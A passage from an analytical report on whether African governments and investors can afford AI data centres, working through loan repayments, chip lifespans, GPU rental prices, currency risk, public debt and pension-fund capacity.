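A long new grid connection would add to this cost. Very large sites are cheaper per megawatt. In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated in *The finances of AI* that a typical one-gigawatt site needed $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. At the same rate, 20 megawatts would cost $760 million up front, but an African buyer ordering 133 racks can't expect the prices that Microsoft gets.

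Cassava Technologies aims to raise $700 million with Nvidia for data centres in several countries, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *Data centre investments are a gamble for Africa*. By these figures, that sum would buy the chips for one 20-megawatt site.

### Why the life of the chips matters most

A borrower who repays a loan in equal yearly instalments pays:

A = P·r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

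A is the yearly payment, P the sum borrowed, r the yearly interest rate and n the number of years. For a 15-year loan, the yearly payment is 10.3% of the sum borrowed at 6% interest and 13.1% at 10%. For a 5-year loan, it is 23.7% at 6% interest and 26.4% at 10%.

A sensible lender matches the length of a loan to the working life of what the loan buys. In the example, a 15-year loan pays for the building and its power equipment, and a 5-year loan pays for the chips.

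| Yearly repayments | At 6% interest | At 10% interest |
|---|---|---|
| Building, power and cooling: $300 million over 15 years | $30.9 million | $39.4 million |
| Chips and servers: $700 million over 5 years | $166.2 million | $184.7 million |
| **Total** | **$197.1 million** | **$224.1 million** |
| Total if the chips also lasted 15 years | $103.0 million | $131.5 million |

Raising the interest rate from 6% to 10% adds $27 million a year. Cutting the life of the chips from 15 years to 5 adds more than $90 million at either rate. A concessional loan for such a project therefore helps with the interest rate but not with the larger problem of short chip life.

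The five-year chip life is a convention, and nobody knows how long these chips will stay profitable. Data Gravity reports that Microsoft, Google and Oracle spread the cost of AI servers over four to six years in their accounts, and that the racks come with a three-year warranty. In Epoch AI's separate cost model of a one-gigawatt American site, the yearly cost was about $8.5 billion in the main version, $13 billion if the computing equipment lasted three years, and $7 billion if it lasted seven. In the 20-megawatt example at 10% interest, a three-year life would raise yearly repayments on the chips from $185 million to $281 million.

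The building lasts far longer than the chips. Loizeau (2026), in *Building AI data centres at half the cost*, puts the life of a traditional data centre at well over 25 years. After five years, the owner in the example has paid off the chips but still owes about $242 million on the building. To keep earning money from it, the owner must buy a second set of chips, and then a third before the building loan ends. At today's prices, the three sets would cost $2.1 billion, seven times as much as the building.

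Each new set may also need building work. Loizeau says a GB300 rack draws up to 142 kilowatts and expects the next generation to draw 220, and Nvidia's longer-term plans include one-megawatt racks. Wiring and pipes that suit the first set may be too small for the second.

### How much computing the site must sell

Repayments make up most of the yearly cost. In a Kenyan example, Jayaram and colleagues assume an electricity price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. At that price, with a fifth more power for cooling and other equipment, the site's electricity would cost about $21 million a year at full load. Staff, maintenance and insurance add another $9 million, bringing the running costs to $30 million. Idle chips use less power, so this total slightly overstates the running costs of a half-empty site.

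Electricity is then about 8% of the total, within the 5% to 15% that Jayaram and colleagues found for AI work in Kenya. They argue that cutting import duties would help more than lowering the power price by a few cents. A 10% duty on $700 million of chips would add $18 million a year in repayments, nearly as much as the electricity bill.

At 10% interest, the site costs $254 million a year. Its 9,600 chips provide 84 million chip-hours a year, a chip-hour being the use of one chip for one hour. If the site sells all of them, it must charge $3.02 per chip-hour to break even. If it charges more, the share it must sell is $3.02 divided by the price. At 6% interest, the break-even price falls to $2.70, and the share is $2.70 divided by the price.

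Customers who rent chips on demand pay by the hour and can leave at any time, while those who reserve them for months or years pay a lower rate. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracked advertised prices for the B300, which is the same generation of chip as those in the GB300 rack. In early November 2026 the median was $9.32 an hour on demand and $5.02 reserved. Another measure stood at $10.85 by 28 November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

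The table shows the site's yearly profit or loss at 10% interest.

| Rental price per chip-hour | 40% sold | 60% sold | 80% sold | Share needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $9.32 (on demand) | +$59 million | +$216 million | +$373 million | 32% |
| $5.02 (reserved) | −$85 million | −$1 million | +$84 million | 60% |
| $3.00 | −$153 million | −$103 million | −$52 million | Over 100% |

No prudent lender would rely on the high profits in the top row. SemiAnalysis reports that most rentals by value take place under contracts, and that buyers don't necessarily pay posted prices. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts the actual price of the older H100 chip at $2.74 in mid-October, against an advertised $3.53. The reserved price is the better guide, though it is also an advertised figure. At that price, the share of its time the site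 would need to sell falls from 60% to 54% if interest is 6%.

These figures also assume that the owner borrows the full cost, although lenders usually want the owner to contribute. If the owner supplied 30%, the site could cover its loan payments by selling 44% of its time at $5.02, but the owner would earn nothing until sales rose further. A loan can therefore be fairly safe for a bank while the project is a poor investment for its owner, which matters when the owner is a government.

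### What if prices fall?

Current rental prices reflect a shortage. The hourly rental price of the B200, a slightly older chip, rose from $2.31 in early March 2026 to $4.95 six weeks later (Tunguz, 2026). At $2.31, the site in the example could not repay its loans even if every chip were in use all year.

If the site sells 80% of its time from the day it opens, starting at $5.02, and the price drops by 20% a year, it covers its costs for two years, falls behind in the third, and ends the fifth about $135 million short.

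New chips are the obvious reason to expect such a fall. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) found that early Vera Rubin racks delivered five times the performance per dollar of GB200 racks when running one large AI model. The GB200 came just before the GB300. Once enough of the newer chips are available, competitors who own them can sell the same answers for much less.

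The same argument has so far been wrong about the H100. The rent on one-year contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, as demand for AI outran the supply of chips. EconoTimes gave $2.95 for the H100 in late November. Before late 2025, according to SemiAnalysis, many people expected newer chips to drive H100 rents down. Prices do eventually fall as chips age. Sarı found that the median price of chips from before 2020 fell from $1.77 to $1.06 in two years, while the newest group's rose from $2.12 to $5.45.

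Evidence from 2026 supports a working life of five years or more for AI chips, but it comes from a single boom. A five-year loan signed now would run until about 2031, and several new generations of chips would come out in that time.

Lenders are wary of relying on the chips themselves as security, though the American company CoreWeave raised $2.3 billion in 2023 with its Nvidia chips as collateral. Reuters' *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (October 2026) reported that banks and investors put a lower value on the chips and the infrastructure around them than Nvidia did. A bank that seized three-year-old racks in Nairobi would also have to find a buyer and ship them, or run the site itself.

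Operators abroad protect their lenders with offtake agreements, long-term contracts in which a customer commits to buy the site's output. SemiAnalysis reports that AI developers sign four- or five-year contracts for 50 megawatts or more, and that operators use these to borrow for the same term. The customer then bears the risk that prices fall. An African site with such a contract from a financially sound customer would be a reasonable lending risk, but few local companies are large enough to sign one.

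### What if customers come slowly?

Jayaram and colleagues at McKinsey report that African data centres can be as little as about 40% full, against averages of 70% to 80% elsewhere. Occupancy is different from how busy the chips are, but both depend on finding customers. Leading operators in East Africa still earn returns of 8% to 15% a year, because they arrived early and can charge a premium. Later arrivals have to offer discounts to win customers, who rarely switch operators. The head of one East African operator told the McKinsey team that newer companies in some markets had unused capacity and made losses in their first few years.

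Customers in Frankfurt or northern Virginia often sign contracts for space before a data centre opens. Africa Business reports that this is much less common in Africa outside South Africa, so investors there wait longer for steady income.

If the chips are already installed, the site loses money while it waits for customers. Suppose it sells 20% of its computing time in the first year, 40% in the second, 60% in the third and 80% in each of the last two, all at $5.02. It falls $255 million behind in the first two years, which is about one year's costs. The last two years recover only part of this, so the site is still $88 million short when the chips are due for replacement.

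Building in stages, as Rack Centre is doing in Lagos, avoids much of the loss. A finished building with no chips costs $39 million a year in repayments, while one full of idle chips costs $224 million. Jayaram and colleagues recommend small sites that grow in phases around a main customer, and they warn that overbuilding could quickly bring returns close to zero or below. But owners who wait to buy chips may find them scarce. SemiAnalysis found in early 2026 that customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

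Lenders in Africa seem to be financing buildings so far. The Kenyan operator IXAfrica secured up to $200 million from South Africa's Rand Merchant Bank to expand its Nairobi site from 2.25 to 22.5 megawatts. That is about $10 million per megawatt, enough for a building but far too little to fill it with AI chips. Absa, another South African bank, lent Teraco about $400 million.

It is uncertain whether demand for AI chips will be stronger than demand for ordinary data centre space. Around 40% of African companies report experimenting with generative AI, according to Jayaram and colleagues, but experiments need very little computing. Baker McKenzie argues that Africa's main obstacle is matching chip prices and power costs to uncertain demand, rather than a shortage of buildings. Lenders make this harder by charging African borrowers more than their record of defaults justifies.

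Many customers can pay an AI company for each answer instead of renting chips. Baker McKenzie reports that the typical price of a million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, fell from about $10 to $2.50 in a year. The firm expects some of that fall to reverse because AI companies have been selling below cost. For now, an African data centre has to compete with those prices.

### What if the currency falls?

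Chips and most other equipment are priced in dollars, so the loans will probably be in dollars too. But a site that serves local banks and ministries may earn its income in naira, cedis or shillings, and its loan becomes harder to repay if that currency falls against the dollar. The Nigerian cloud companies that attract customers by billing in naira have taken on this risk.

In the best case, the site sells 80% of its time at the reserved price and makes a yearly profit of $84 million. If the local currency then loses 30% of its dollar value, income falls from $338 million to $236 million, while loan repayments stay at $224 million. Even if all the running costs are local and become cheaper in dollars, the site loses about $9 million a year. It would have to sell 83% of its time to break even, up from 60%.

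Each dollar would now cost 43% more in local money. The owner could raise local prices, but customers whose income had not risen might leave. Billing in dollars only moves the risk to the customers. Foreign customers who pay in dollars are a better hedge, though they can choose a site in another country.

Borrowing in local currency removes most of the danger, if a lender is willing. At 20% interest, the site would need to sell about 78% of its time at $5.02 to break even. That is harder than selling 60% but easier than selling 83%, and inflation would probably let the owner raise prices while repayments stayed fixed. The dollar loan is cheaper only while the local currency keeps its value. With either loan, the next set of chips will still have to be bought in dollars.

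### Is an ordinary data centre safer?

A lender risks less money on an ordinary data centre than on an AI one, mainly because the owner usually rents out space and power while customers buy their own servers. In their Kenyan example, Jayaram and colleagues estimate that servers make up 50% to 70% of the monthly cost of ordinary computing and 60% to 80% for AI.

| | Ordinary data centre | AI data centre |
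|---|---|---|
| Typical size of a new site (Baker McKenzie) | 10 to 25 MW | 100 MW or more |
| Who buys the servers | Usually the customers | Often the owner |
| Cost of 20 MW to the owner | About $226 million | About $1 billion |
| Yearly repayments at 10% | About $30 million | About $224 million |
| Yearly loss with 40% sold | About $20 million | About $85 million |

The first column uses the Africa Data Centres Association's average building cost, the same $9 million for staff, maintenance and insurance, and a rent of $196 per kilowatt a month, which Data Gravity gives for large customers in North America. Customers pay for their own electricity. With these figures, an ordinary site must be about 82% full to break even, so it is not an easy investment either. African operators presumably survive at lower occupancy by charging more and building in stages. But mistakes at an ordinary site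 cost less, and the owner has 15 years or longer to correct them.

A middle option is to build a hall with the wiring and cooling for AI and let customers install their own chips. The owner then risks about $300 million instead of $1 billion.

Loizeau describes specialist AI cloud companies that build data centres for about half the usual capital cost per megawatt, partly by leaving out backup generators and duplicate power equipment. If the power fails during training, the computers can resume from the last saved point. This method depends on a reliable grid and suits training or other work that can wait. Payment checks and other services that need nearby computers also need the expensive backup.

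### The state as owner and as customer

When a private data centre fails, its shareholders lose money first, then its lenders. When the state owns the site or guarantees its debt, taxpayers cover the loss. In the example, that loss would be $85 million a year if the centre sold 40% of its capacity at the reserved price.

The usual argument for state ownership is that a government may be able to borrow more cheaply, through concessional loans that a company can't get. In the example, borrowing at 6% instead of 10% saves $27 million a year. Selling another 6% of the site's computing time would earn the same amount, so a private operator that sold that much more would cancel out the state's advantage. State ownership makes more sense for security files and population registers, where the government wants control and doesn't expect a profit.

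The Institute for Security Studies, an African research organisation, calls data-centre investment a gamble. It notes that servers and chips need replacing every few years, unlike roads or power plants, and concludes that governments short of cash can't cover the cost alone. They would have to borrow more or attract foreign investors, but foreign direct investment in Africa fell by 42% in the first half of 2025. Data centres also create few permanent jobs. About 600 million Africans lack electricity, and the institute warns of unrest if citizens come to see the sites as vanity projects. It cites the Canadian policy expert Lawrence Zhang, who would rather governments protected their data through contracts, encryption and purchasing rules than through costly new buildings.

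The arithmetic supports the point about replacement. The criticism applies less well to a privately financed site where the state takes no risk, since a ministry could not have spent that money on schools. The article does not argue that the sites would lose money, and at current prices a busy one would be very profitable.

Supporters reply that governments can reduce the risk by becoming anchor customers, large early tenants whose contracts reassure lenders and other users. Jayaram and colleagues expect governments to fill this role if their plans for digital services succeed. Kenya's eCitizen portal already has 13.5 million users, and a World Bank programme has started about 70 digital projects in 37 countries since 2019.

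A long government contract works well for an ordinary data centre, because ministries will need to store records for decades and would buy most of that storage anyway. The case is much weaker for AI chips. A government that reserved 30% of the example site at $5.02 would pay about $127 million a year, and most of the records that have good reason to stay in the country need few AI chips. If officials used only a fraction of what they had reserved, the contract would be a subsidy that protected the lender by moving the risk to taxpayers.

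A more careful government could start by committing to buy as much computing as its tax office, hospitals and universities already use or have tested, for the five-year life of the chips. The operator could then size the first phase to match and find private customers for the rest.

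## Can African governments afford to borrow for it?

Some can, but many cannot borrow safely. At the end of 2025, about half the countries in sub-Saharan Africa were in debt distress or at high risk of it, and a typical government in the region spends about 13% of its revenue on interest. If a government pays 10% interest and collects 16% of GDP in tax, each borrowed dollar must add about 63 cents to GDP every year for the extra tax to cover the interest. The Commission also advises governments to collect more tax, which is safer than borrowing but is slow and can be politically dangerous.

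### What governments already owe

Estimates of public debt depend on which countries they cover. The World Bank's figure for sub-Saharan Africa in October 2026 was about 57% of GDP, according to allAfrica's *Liberia* (2026). The credit rating agency Moody's expects a fall from 62.4% in 2025 to 56.6% in 2027 (Addamah, *Zambia and Ethiopia tipped for biggest debt declines*, 2026). The Commission's average for the whole continent, which includes heavily indebted North Africa, was 63.5% for 2026. All three organisations found that debt had levelled off or begun to fall.

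In allAfrica's *African Countries Face Rising Economic Risks* (2026), Danny Bradlow, a specialist in development finance, cites UN figures showing that Africa's public debt has grown about four times as fast as its GDP since 2010. Governments have since reduced their primary deficits, the amount by which spending, excluding interest, exceeds revenue. The World Bank expected sub-Saharan Africa's primary deficit to shrink from 3.2% of GDP in 2020 to zero in 2026. Most of what these governments now borrow therefore goes on interest, which costs them roughly 3% of GDP.

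Zeine Zeidane, who heads the International Monetary Fund's Africa department, gave the figure of 13% of revenue in October 2026, according to Camara (2026). Governments also have to repay what they borrowed. The World Bank projected that interest and repayments on foreign debt alone would take 18.2% of revenue in 2025, up from 15.4% a year earlier. Repayments rose from $37 billion to $59.2 billion as bonds and bank loans fell due, and the Bank expected them to stay near $50 billion a year until 2028. Any new dollar loan for a data centre would add to these debts.

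African countries spent more than $70 per person on interest between 2021 and 2023, compared with $44 on health and $63 on education, according to the Commission's overview paper for the Tangier meeting. In the executive summary of its 2026 report, the Commission described debt payments as "constraining the fiscal space for development financing".

The IMF and the World Bank class a government as in debt distress when it has missed debt payments or is renegotiating them, and as at high risk when they think this could happen soon. The World Bank counted 25 of 48 countries in sub-Saharan Africa in these two groups at the end of 2025. In 2014 there were eight (World Bank, 2025). BusinessDay reported that the IMF counted about 20 in October 2025, with 14 at high risk and six in distress. The two counts probably cover slightly different countries and dates. Of the World Bank's 25 countries, 22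 are low-income or lower-middle-income, and these would find it hardest to pay for an AI data centre.

### War and the price of new debt

The conflict in the Middle East escalated sharply on 28 February 2026, disrupting shipping through the Strait of Hormuz and raising the prices of fuel and fertiliser. In April the IMF lowered its 2026 growth forecast for sub-Saharan Africa by 0.3 points to 4.3% and predicted that median inflation would reach 5% by the end of the year, according to its *Press Briefing Transcript* (2026). By October it had raised the growth forecast to 4.5%, which suggests it expected less damage to growth than it had in April.

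The damage to governments' finances may last longer. Aid fell sharply in 2025, and the IMF expects another 12% drop in 2026. Zeidane said this left "little room to absorb another shock" (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF says African economies performing well despite shocks from the Iran war*). The World Bank warned that the war could also lead Gulf sovereign wealth funds to delay projects in Africa, including data centres. Gulf countries had announced more than $100 billion in new investment in sub-Saharan Africa in 2022 and 2023, so the war threatens one of the main alternatives to government borrowing.

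The Commission's forecasts look dated for the same reason. It wrote its overview paper in December 2025 and expected falling oil prices to help bring inflation down. The executive summary came out nearly five weeks after the war escalated, and in it the Commission still expected inflation to ease.

A bond's yield is the yearly return an investor earns on the price they pay for it. A government selling new bonds has to offer roughly the yield on its existing ones. Investors usually start from the yield on American or German government bonds and add a spread, an extra return for the risk that an African government won't pay. A government can therefore reform its budget, narrow its spread and still pay more to borrow because American yields have risen. Africa Confidential's *Growth upgrade fails to ease debt squeeze* (2026) reported in October that high American and European yields were keeping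 foreign borrowing expensive even though African currencies had recovered.

### Morocco, Kenya and Ghana

Morocco, Kenya and Ghana each owed roughly 65% to 70% of GDP at the end of 2024, but borrowing for AI infrastructure would be a very different decision for each.

Morocco borrows cheaply. It paid about 4% to 5% on euro bonds in March 2025, and the rating agency S&P restored its investment-grade rating that September. Many large funds are not allowed to buy bonds without such a rating. Morocco also collects more than a quarter of GDP in tax. It could probably borrow $1 billion for a data centre without alarming investors, though the Commission notes that wages, infrastructure and social spending were already widening the country's deficit.

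Kenya has kept paying its debts, but its borrowing has been expensive. It offered investors more than 10% on a dollar bond in February 2024, when they doubted that it could repay an older one. By October 2025 it could borrow at about 8% to 9%. Part of the gap with Morocco reflects the difference between euro and dollar interest rates, but most of it reflects risk. Moody's expects Kenya to spend about 35% of government revenue on interest in 2027, nearly three times the IMF's figure for a typical country. At that level, interest on a loan for even a well-chosen project competes with teachers' salaries for government revenue from the first payment.

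Ghana stopped paying most of its foreign debt in December 2022 and spent the next two years renegotiating it. Its bondholders accepted a loss of about 37%. Moody's now has a positive outlook on Ghana, which means it is more likely to raise the country's rating than to lower it. But the World Bank listed Ghana among the countries that passed the 2026 rise in fuel prices on to consumers because they had little money to soften it. A large loan for AI chips would use up the room to borrow that Ghana has just regained.

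### When borrowing lowers the burden

Economists usually measure a government's debt against GDP, because a larger economy can support more debt. The ratio changes from one year to the next as follows:

change in the debt ratio = (r − g)/(1 + g) × debt ratio − primary balance

Here r is the average interest rate on the debt, g is the growth rate of GDP, and the primary balance is revenue minus non-interest spending, as a share of GDP. Both r and g include inflation. If g is higher than r, the debt ratio falls even when the primary balance is zero.

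Sub-Saharan Africa is in that position now. Interest payments of 3% of GDP on debt of 57% of GDP imply an average rate of about 5.3%. The World Bank forecasts growth of 4.3% and median inflation of 5.5%, which together make g about 10%. With a primary balance of zero, the debt ratio would fall by about 2.5 points in a year, close to the pace that Moody's forecasts. But the 5.3% average includes old, cheap loans, and a government borrowing today at 9% has a much smaller margin.

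Suppose a country has a GDP of $50 billion, debt of 60% of GDP and a primary balance of zero. It borrows $1 billion, or 2% of GDP, for the 20-megawatt AI site in the earlier example.

| | Interest rate (r) | Growth including inflation (g) | Change in debt ratio without the project | Change with the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good year | 8% | 10% | −1.1 points | +0.9 points |
| Bad year | 10% | 6% | +2.3 points | +4.3 points |

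If the project earned nothing and the government borrowed to pay the interest on it, the extra 2 points of debt would shrink to 1.7 after ten good years or grow to 2.9 after ten bad ones. Growth can therefore make up for a disappointing project only while the growth rate stays above the interest rate.

A fall in the currency can raise the debt ratio more than borrowing for the project does. If half of this country's debt is in dollars and the dollar becomes 25% more expensive, its debt rises from 60% to 67.5% of GDP, even if GDP doesn't change. The Commission reports that Angola, Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria, South Africa and Zambia each owe more than 80% of their external debt in dollars.

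### What the project has to earn

To cover the interest on a $1 billion loan at 10%, a project must bring the government an extra $100 million in revenue each year. If that revenue comes from taxes, the project has to raise GDP by much more than $100 million, because the government collects only part of any extra output.

The table shows how much extra GDP a project must generate each year for every $100 borrowed.

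| Interest rate | Tax takes 10% of extra GDP | Tax takes 15.8% | Tax takes 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $20 | $13 | $8 |
| 6% | $60 | $38 | $24 |
| 10% | $100 | $63 | $40 |

The middle column uses the Commission's upper figure for the average African tax take. Very few public projects return 63% of their cost to the economy every year, so a government that borrows at 10% usually needs users to pay as well. A state-owned data centre would charge its customers, and tax would need to cover only the shortfall. In the earlier example, a site that sold 40% of its computing time at the reserved price lost $85 million a year. It would have to raise GDP by about $540 million a year for the extra tax to cover that loss.

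Covering the interest is enough for an asset that lasts, such as a road, because the government can refinance the loan while GDP grows. It isn't enough for AI chips, because after five years the government would still owe the full $700 million it borrowed and would need another loan to replace the chips.

### Four kinds of commitment

The typical terms below vary widely between countries.

| | Yearly cost | Usual term | Currency | Main danger for the state |
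|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concessional loan | Up to about 3% | 25 to 40 years | Usually foreign | A fall in the local currency |
| Domestic bond | Often above 10% | Mostly under 10 years | Local | Frequent refinancing, and less credit for businesses |
| Foreign-currency bond | About 4% to 10% in 2024 and 2025 | 5 to 12 years, sometimes longer | Dollars or euros | A fall in the local currency, and the whole sum falling due at once |
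| State guarantee | Little or nothing at first | The same as the guaranteed loan | The same as the guaranteed loan | Having to repay the loan if the borrower defaults |

A concessional loan of $100 million at 2% over 30 years costs about $4.5 million a year, including repayment. A ten-year dollar bond at 9% costs $9 million a year in interest, and the government must then repay the whole $100 million on a single day. Governments normally raise that money by selling another bond, so they can default if nobody will lend to them for a few months.

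Concessional money is the obvious choice, but less of it is available. Radio Generation's *IMF warns Sub-Saharan Africa’s recovery at risk from global shocks* reported the IMF's concern about falling concessional lending and a "structural break in aid flows". Bradlow cites research showing that World Bank financing for developing countries has grown by only about 1% a year in real terms since 2000. A 30-year loan is much better suited to power lines, fibre-optic cable and the building itself than to AI chips, because it would outlast about six sets of them.

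Domestic bonds avoid the currency risk but often cost more. The IMF found in October 2025 that new domestic borrowing was "significantly more expensive than external borrowing" in several countries, Africanews (2025) reported. The IMF also found that local banks' holdings of government debt were growing faster in sub-Saharan Africa than elsewhere. If banks lend to the government to build a data centre, they could have less to lend to its future customers. They also risk losses if the government can't repay in full, as happened in Ghana when the government restructured its domestic bonds in 2023.

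Many governments leave loan guarantees out of their main debt figures, even though guarantees cost them money when borrowers default. If a borrower has a one-in-five chance of defaulting on a $100 million loan, and the lender would then recover half its money, the guarantee has an expected cost of $10 million. A careful finance ministry would set that sum aside when it signed the guarantee.

Mozambique is the best-known warning. In 2013 and 2014, officials guaranteed about $2 billion of loans to three state companies for tuna boats and coastal security, and hid most of the debt from parliament and the IMF. When the loans became public in 2016, the IMF and other donors suspended their support, the currency fell sharply and the government defaulted.

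Long purchase contracts can create a similar liability. Ghana agreed in the 2010s to pay private power producers for their plants' capacity whether or not it used the electricity. In 2019 its finance minister put the cost of unneeded capacity at more than $500 million a year. A government that becomes the anchor customer for an AI data centre makes the same kind of promise, to pay for computing time even if it goes unused.

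### Raising more tax

Tax revenue averages about 16% of GDP in Africa and about a third in rich countries. Within Africa, it ranges from less than 10% in Nigeria, by most recent estimates, to more than a quarter in Morocco, South Africa and Tunisia. Kenya collects about 16% and Ghana about 14%. The IMF's *Sub Saharan Africa* (2025) lists raising revenue and improving debt management as the region's two broad priorities.

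According to the African Development Bank's *African Economic Outlook 2026*, African governments fail to collect nearly $469 billion in tax because of weak compliance, administration and tax policy. This is an upper limit rather than a target. It equals almost 14% of the continent's GDP, so collecting it all would nearly double the average government's tax revenue. Even 1% of it, or $4.7 billion, is more than the cost of the 238 megawatts of ordinary data-centre capacity that companies are building in Africa.

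For the country with a GDP of $50 billion, raising tax revenue by 1% of GDP would bring in $500 million a year, about twice the yearly cost of the 20-megawatt AI site, and that revenue would continue after the chips wore out.

Digital systems can help because they let a tax office compare a company's returns with its invoices, imports and bank records. The Commission cites two results. The $480 million that Kenya recovered seems plausible for such a system. South Africa's 293.7 billion rand is far larger, equal to about a sixth of all the tax the country collected that year, so ordinary audits and debt collection probably account for much of it.

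Using technology to collect existing taxes is different from putting a new tax on technology. In 2022 Ghana introduced a 1.5% levy on electronic transfers, including mobile money. Many people went back to cash, and the levy raised less than a tenth of the government's original forecast for the year. Ghana cut the rate and then abolished the levy in 2025. A tax like this works against the 2026 report's aim of bringing more people into the digital economy.

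New taxes can also lead to violence. In June 2024, Kenya's president withdrew tax increases worth about $2.7 billion after police fired on protesters who had entered parliament. The government wanted the money partly to pay interest on its debt, and the protests help explain why it still borrows so much. Collecting more from people and companies that evade tax is easier to defend, but training auditors and building reliable records takes years.

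### The argument for borrowing anyway

Supporters of borrowing point first to how little Africa invests. The African Development Bank estimates that the continent's capital stock must grow by about 8.7% a year by 2030, up from 3.3%, for economic growth to reach 7%. Few governments could pay for that from current tax revenue. It is also reasonable for future taxpayers to help pay for assets they will use.

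If a $1 billion project would earn the government 15% a year and the loan would cost 10%, each year of delay also costs the government $50 million. This is a good argument for building power and fibre-optic networks soon, since they last for decades and other investments depend on them. The argument is weaker for chips, because a buyer who waits may get much more computing for the same money, except when rental prices are rising, as in 2026, and a site that is already open could earn a great deal.

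Many African officials also believe that credit ratings overstate the risk of lending to their governments. Bradlow writes that African countries often pay more to borrow than comparable countries elsewhere. In 2023, UNDP estimated that subjective judgements in ratings had cost African countries about $74.5 billion in extra interest and lost funding. Rating agencies have few analysts in Africa. A poor rating can also make default more likely by raising the interest a government pays.

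Zambia, Ghana and Ethiopia all defaulted between 2020 and 2023, so prejudice alone doesn't explain why investors had demanded high returns from them. Moody's has also become more optimistic as finances have improved, and eight countries in the region, including Nigeria, South Africa and Zambia, now have positive outlooks.

African institutions have responded by setting up their own rating agency, the Africa Credit Rating Agency. *Financing Africa's Future* (2026), by the African debt campaign network AFRODAD, welcomed its launch in October. The agency may help local investors judge African companies and smaller governments that the big agencies rarely cover. It will lower the cost of dollar bonds only if foreign investors trust it, which will depend on whether it is willing to give African governments bad ratings.

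Fairer credit ratings would save governments more on their total debt than on a data centre. Lowering the interest rate by one percentage point would cut yearly repayments on the 20-megawatt AI site by about $7 million, from $224 million. The same reduction across all of the example country's debt would save $300 million a year once the country had refinanced its old loans.

### Railways, ports and industrial parks

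Africa has borrowed heavily for infrastructure before, with mixed results. Debt rose rapidly after 2010, but productivity barely grew. Falling commodity prices and the pandemic explain part of this, so it doesn't prove that the projects failed. Still, the loans don't seem to have transformed the region's economies.

Kenya borrowed about $3.2 billion from a Chinese state bank for a railway from Mombasa to Nairobi, which opened in 2017. The trains run and passengers like them, but in the early years freight and fares didn't cover the running costs, and the government tried to make importers send containers by rail. The railway was meant to reach Uganda, whose cargo would have helped fill the trains, but construction stopped near Naivasha when the money ran out. Kenya had to repay its loans in dollars regardless of how much the railway earned in shillings.

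Morocco had more success with the Tanger Med port. The state paid for much of it with public money and loans, but signed international companies to run the container terminals before the port opened in 2007. Shipping lines pay in foreign currency, which makes foreign debt safer. The port now handles more containers than any other in Africa.

The World Bank draws a similar contrast between two industrial zones. Ethiopia paid for power, roads and training at the Hawassa Industrial Park before approaching investors, and by 2019 the park employed 25,000 workers and exported $240 million a year. Nigeria's Calabar Free Trade Zone relied on a port that was never dredged, and it never filled more than a quarter of its space. A data centre with an unreliable grid and no signed customers would resemble Calabar.

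A good project helps a government repay a loan only if the rest of its finances are sound. Ethiopia had trouble with its other debts despite the Hawassa industrial park. The country lost duty-free access to the American market in 2022 because of the war in Tigray, some of the park's customers left, and the government defaulted on its only international bond in December 2023.

African governments often select and manage projects poorly. The African Development Bank estimates that they lose more than 40% of their public investment to inefficiency. At that rate, a $1 billion programme produces less than $600 million worth of useful assets, and an asset that should return 15% of its cost returns less than 9%. The bank also says that ending these losses could free up to $299 billion a year. That figure looks too high, because governments would have to be investing about $700 billion a year, or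 a fifth of Africa's GDP, to lose that much.

### What else the money could do

Interest payments already exceed public spending on health or education in four out of five African countries, according to the World Bank. An underused AI site would lose $85 million a year, equal to the public health budget for about 1.9 million people at the average of $44 each. A successful site would pay for itself and take nothing from clinics, but private shareholders can bear the risk of failure more easily than patients can.

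In the larger markets, private companies are willing to invest, and a state-owned competitor with cheap loans could drive them away. Public borrowing is easier to justify where no company will invest, or for storing sensitive state records, which needs only small, ordinary data centres.

The World Bank devoted its October 2026 update on Africa to preparing for AI. According to Whitehead (2026), in *World Bank Tells Sub-Saharan Africa to Build Small AI, Not Frontier Systems*, the Bank saw the greatest opportunity in affordable, locally adapted applications that run on slow networks. It wanted more investment in computing, as well as in reliable electricity, cheaper internet access, digital skills and good data. Fibre-optic cable is one alternative to spending on AI sites. Nigeria plans to lay 90,000 kilometres of it, which should cost about $2 billion, including $500 million from the World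 Bank. At that price, the $1 billion for one 20-megawatt AI site would pay for about 45,000 kilometres of cable, which would keep carrying data long after the site's first three sets of chips had worn out.

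## Can pension funds, sovereign wealth funds and blended finance pay for it?

They can pay for part of it, mainly the buildings. African pension funds hold about $613 billion by the highest recent count, and data centres need an estimated $10 billion to $20 billion by 2030, excluding the servers. But about 70% of the pension money is in South Africa, and funds elsewhere have lent much of theirs to governments. Most sovereign wealth funds cannot easily invest in a data centre at home, and blended finance has attracted little private money in the poorest countries.

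### How much money there is

Counts of African savings differ mainly in which countries and institutions they include.

| Count | Pension funds | Sovereign wealth funds | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mo Ibrahim Foundation, 2025 | $217 billion | $128 billion or $148 billion | Pension data for 17 countries, some of it from 2017 |
| Africa Finance Corporation, 2025 | $455 billion | $150 billion | Estimates for the whole continent |
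| Africa Finance Corporation, 2026 | $613 billion | $164 billion | The same, at the end of 2025 |
| Global SWF, 2025 | Nearly $1 trillion for both, plus central banks | | State-owned investors only |

The lowest figures come from the Mo Ibrahim Foundation's *Financing the Africa We Want* (2025), which relies on pension data from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. At least 50 African countries have pension programmes, but most don't publish their size. The data also seem to miss much of South Africa's pension money. The foundation puts the country's pension funds at $119.4 billion, yet reports that one association of South African funds manages more than $160 billion. The Government Employees Pension Fund, the continent's largest, is governed by its own law and may fall outside the OECD's count.

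The Africa Finance Corporation (AFC), a development bank that finances infrastructure, produced the middle two estimates. African Business' *Africa can fund infrastructure with $4 trillion of own assets* (2025) reported the first. The second is part of a larger total in the AFC's *Africa Strengthens Foundations to Lead Its Own Financing* (2026), which claims that African capital outside the commercial banks exceeds $2 trillion. That total includes insurance companies, development banks and central bank reserves. Central banks need their reserves to pay for imports and support the currency, and development banks already lend for development.

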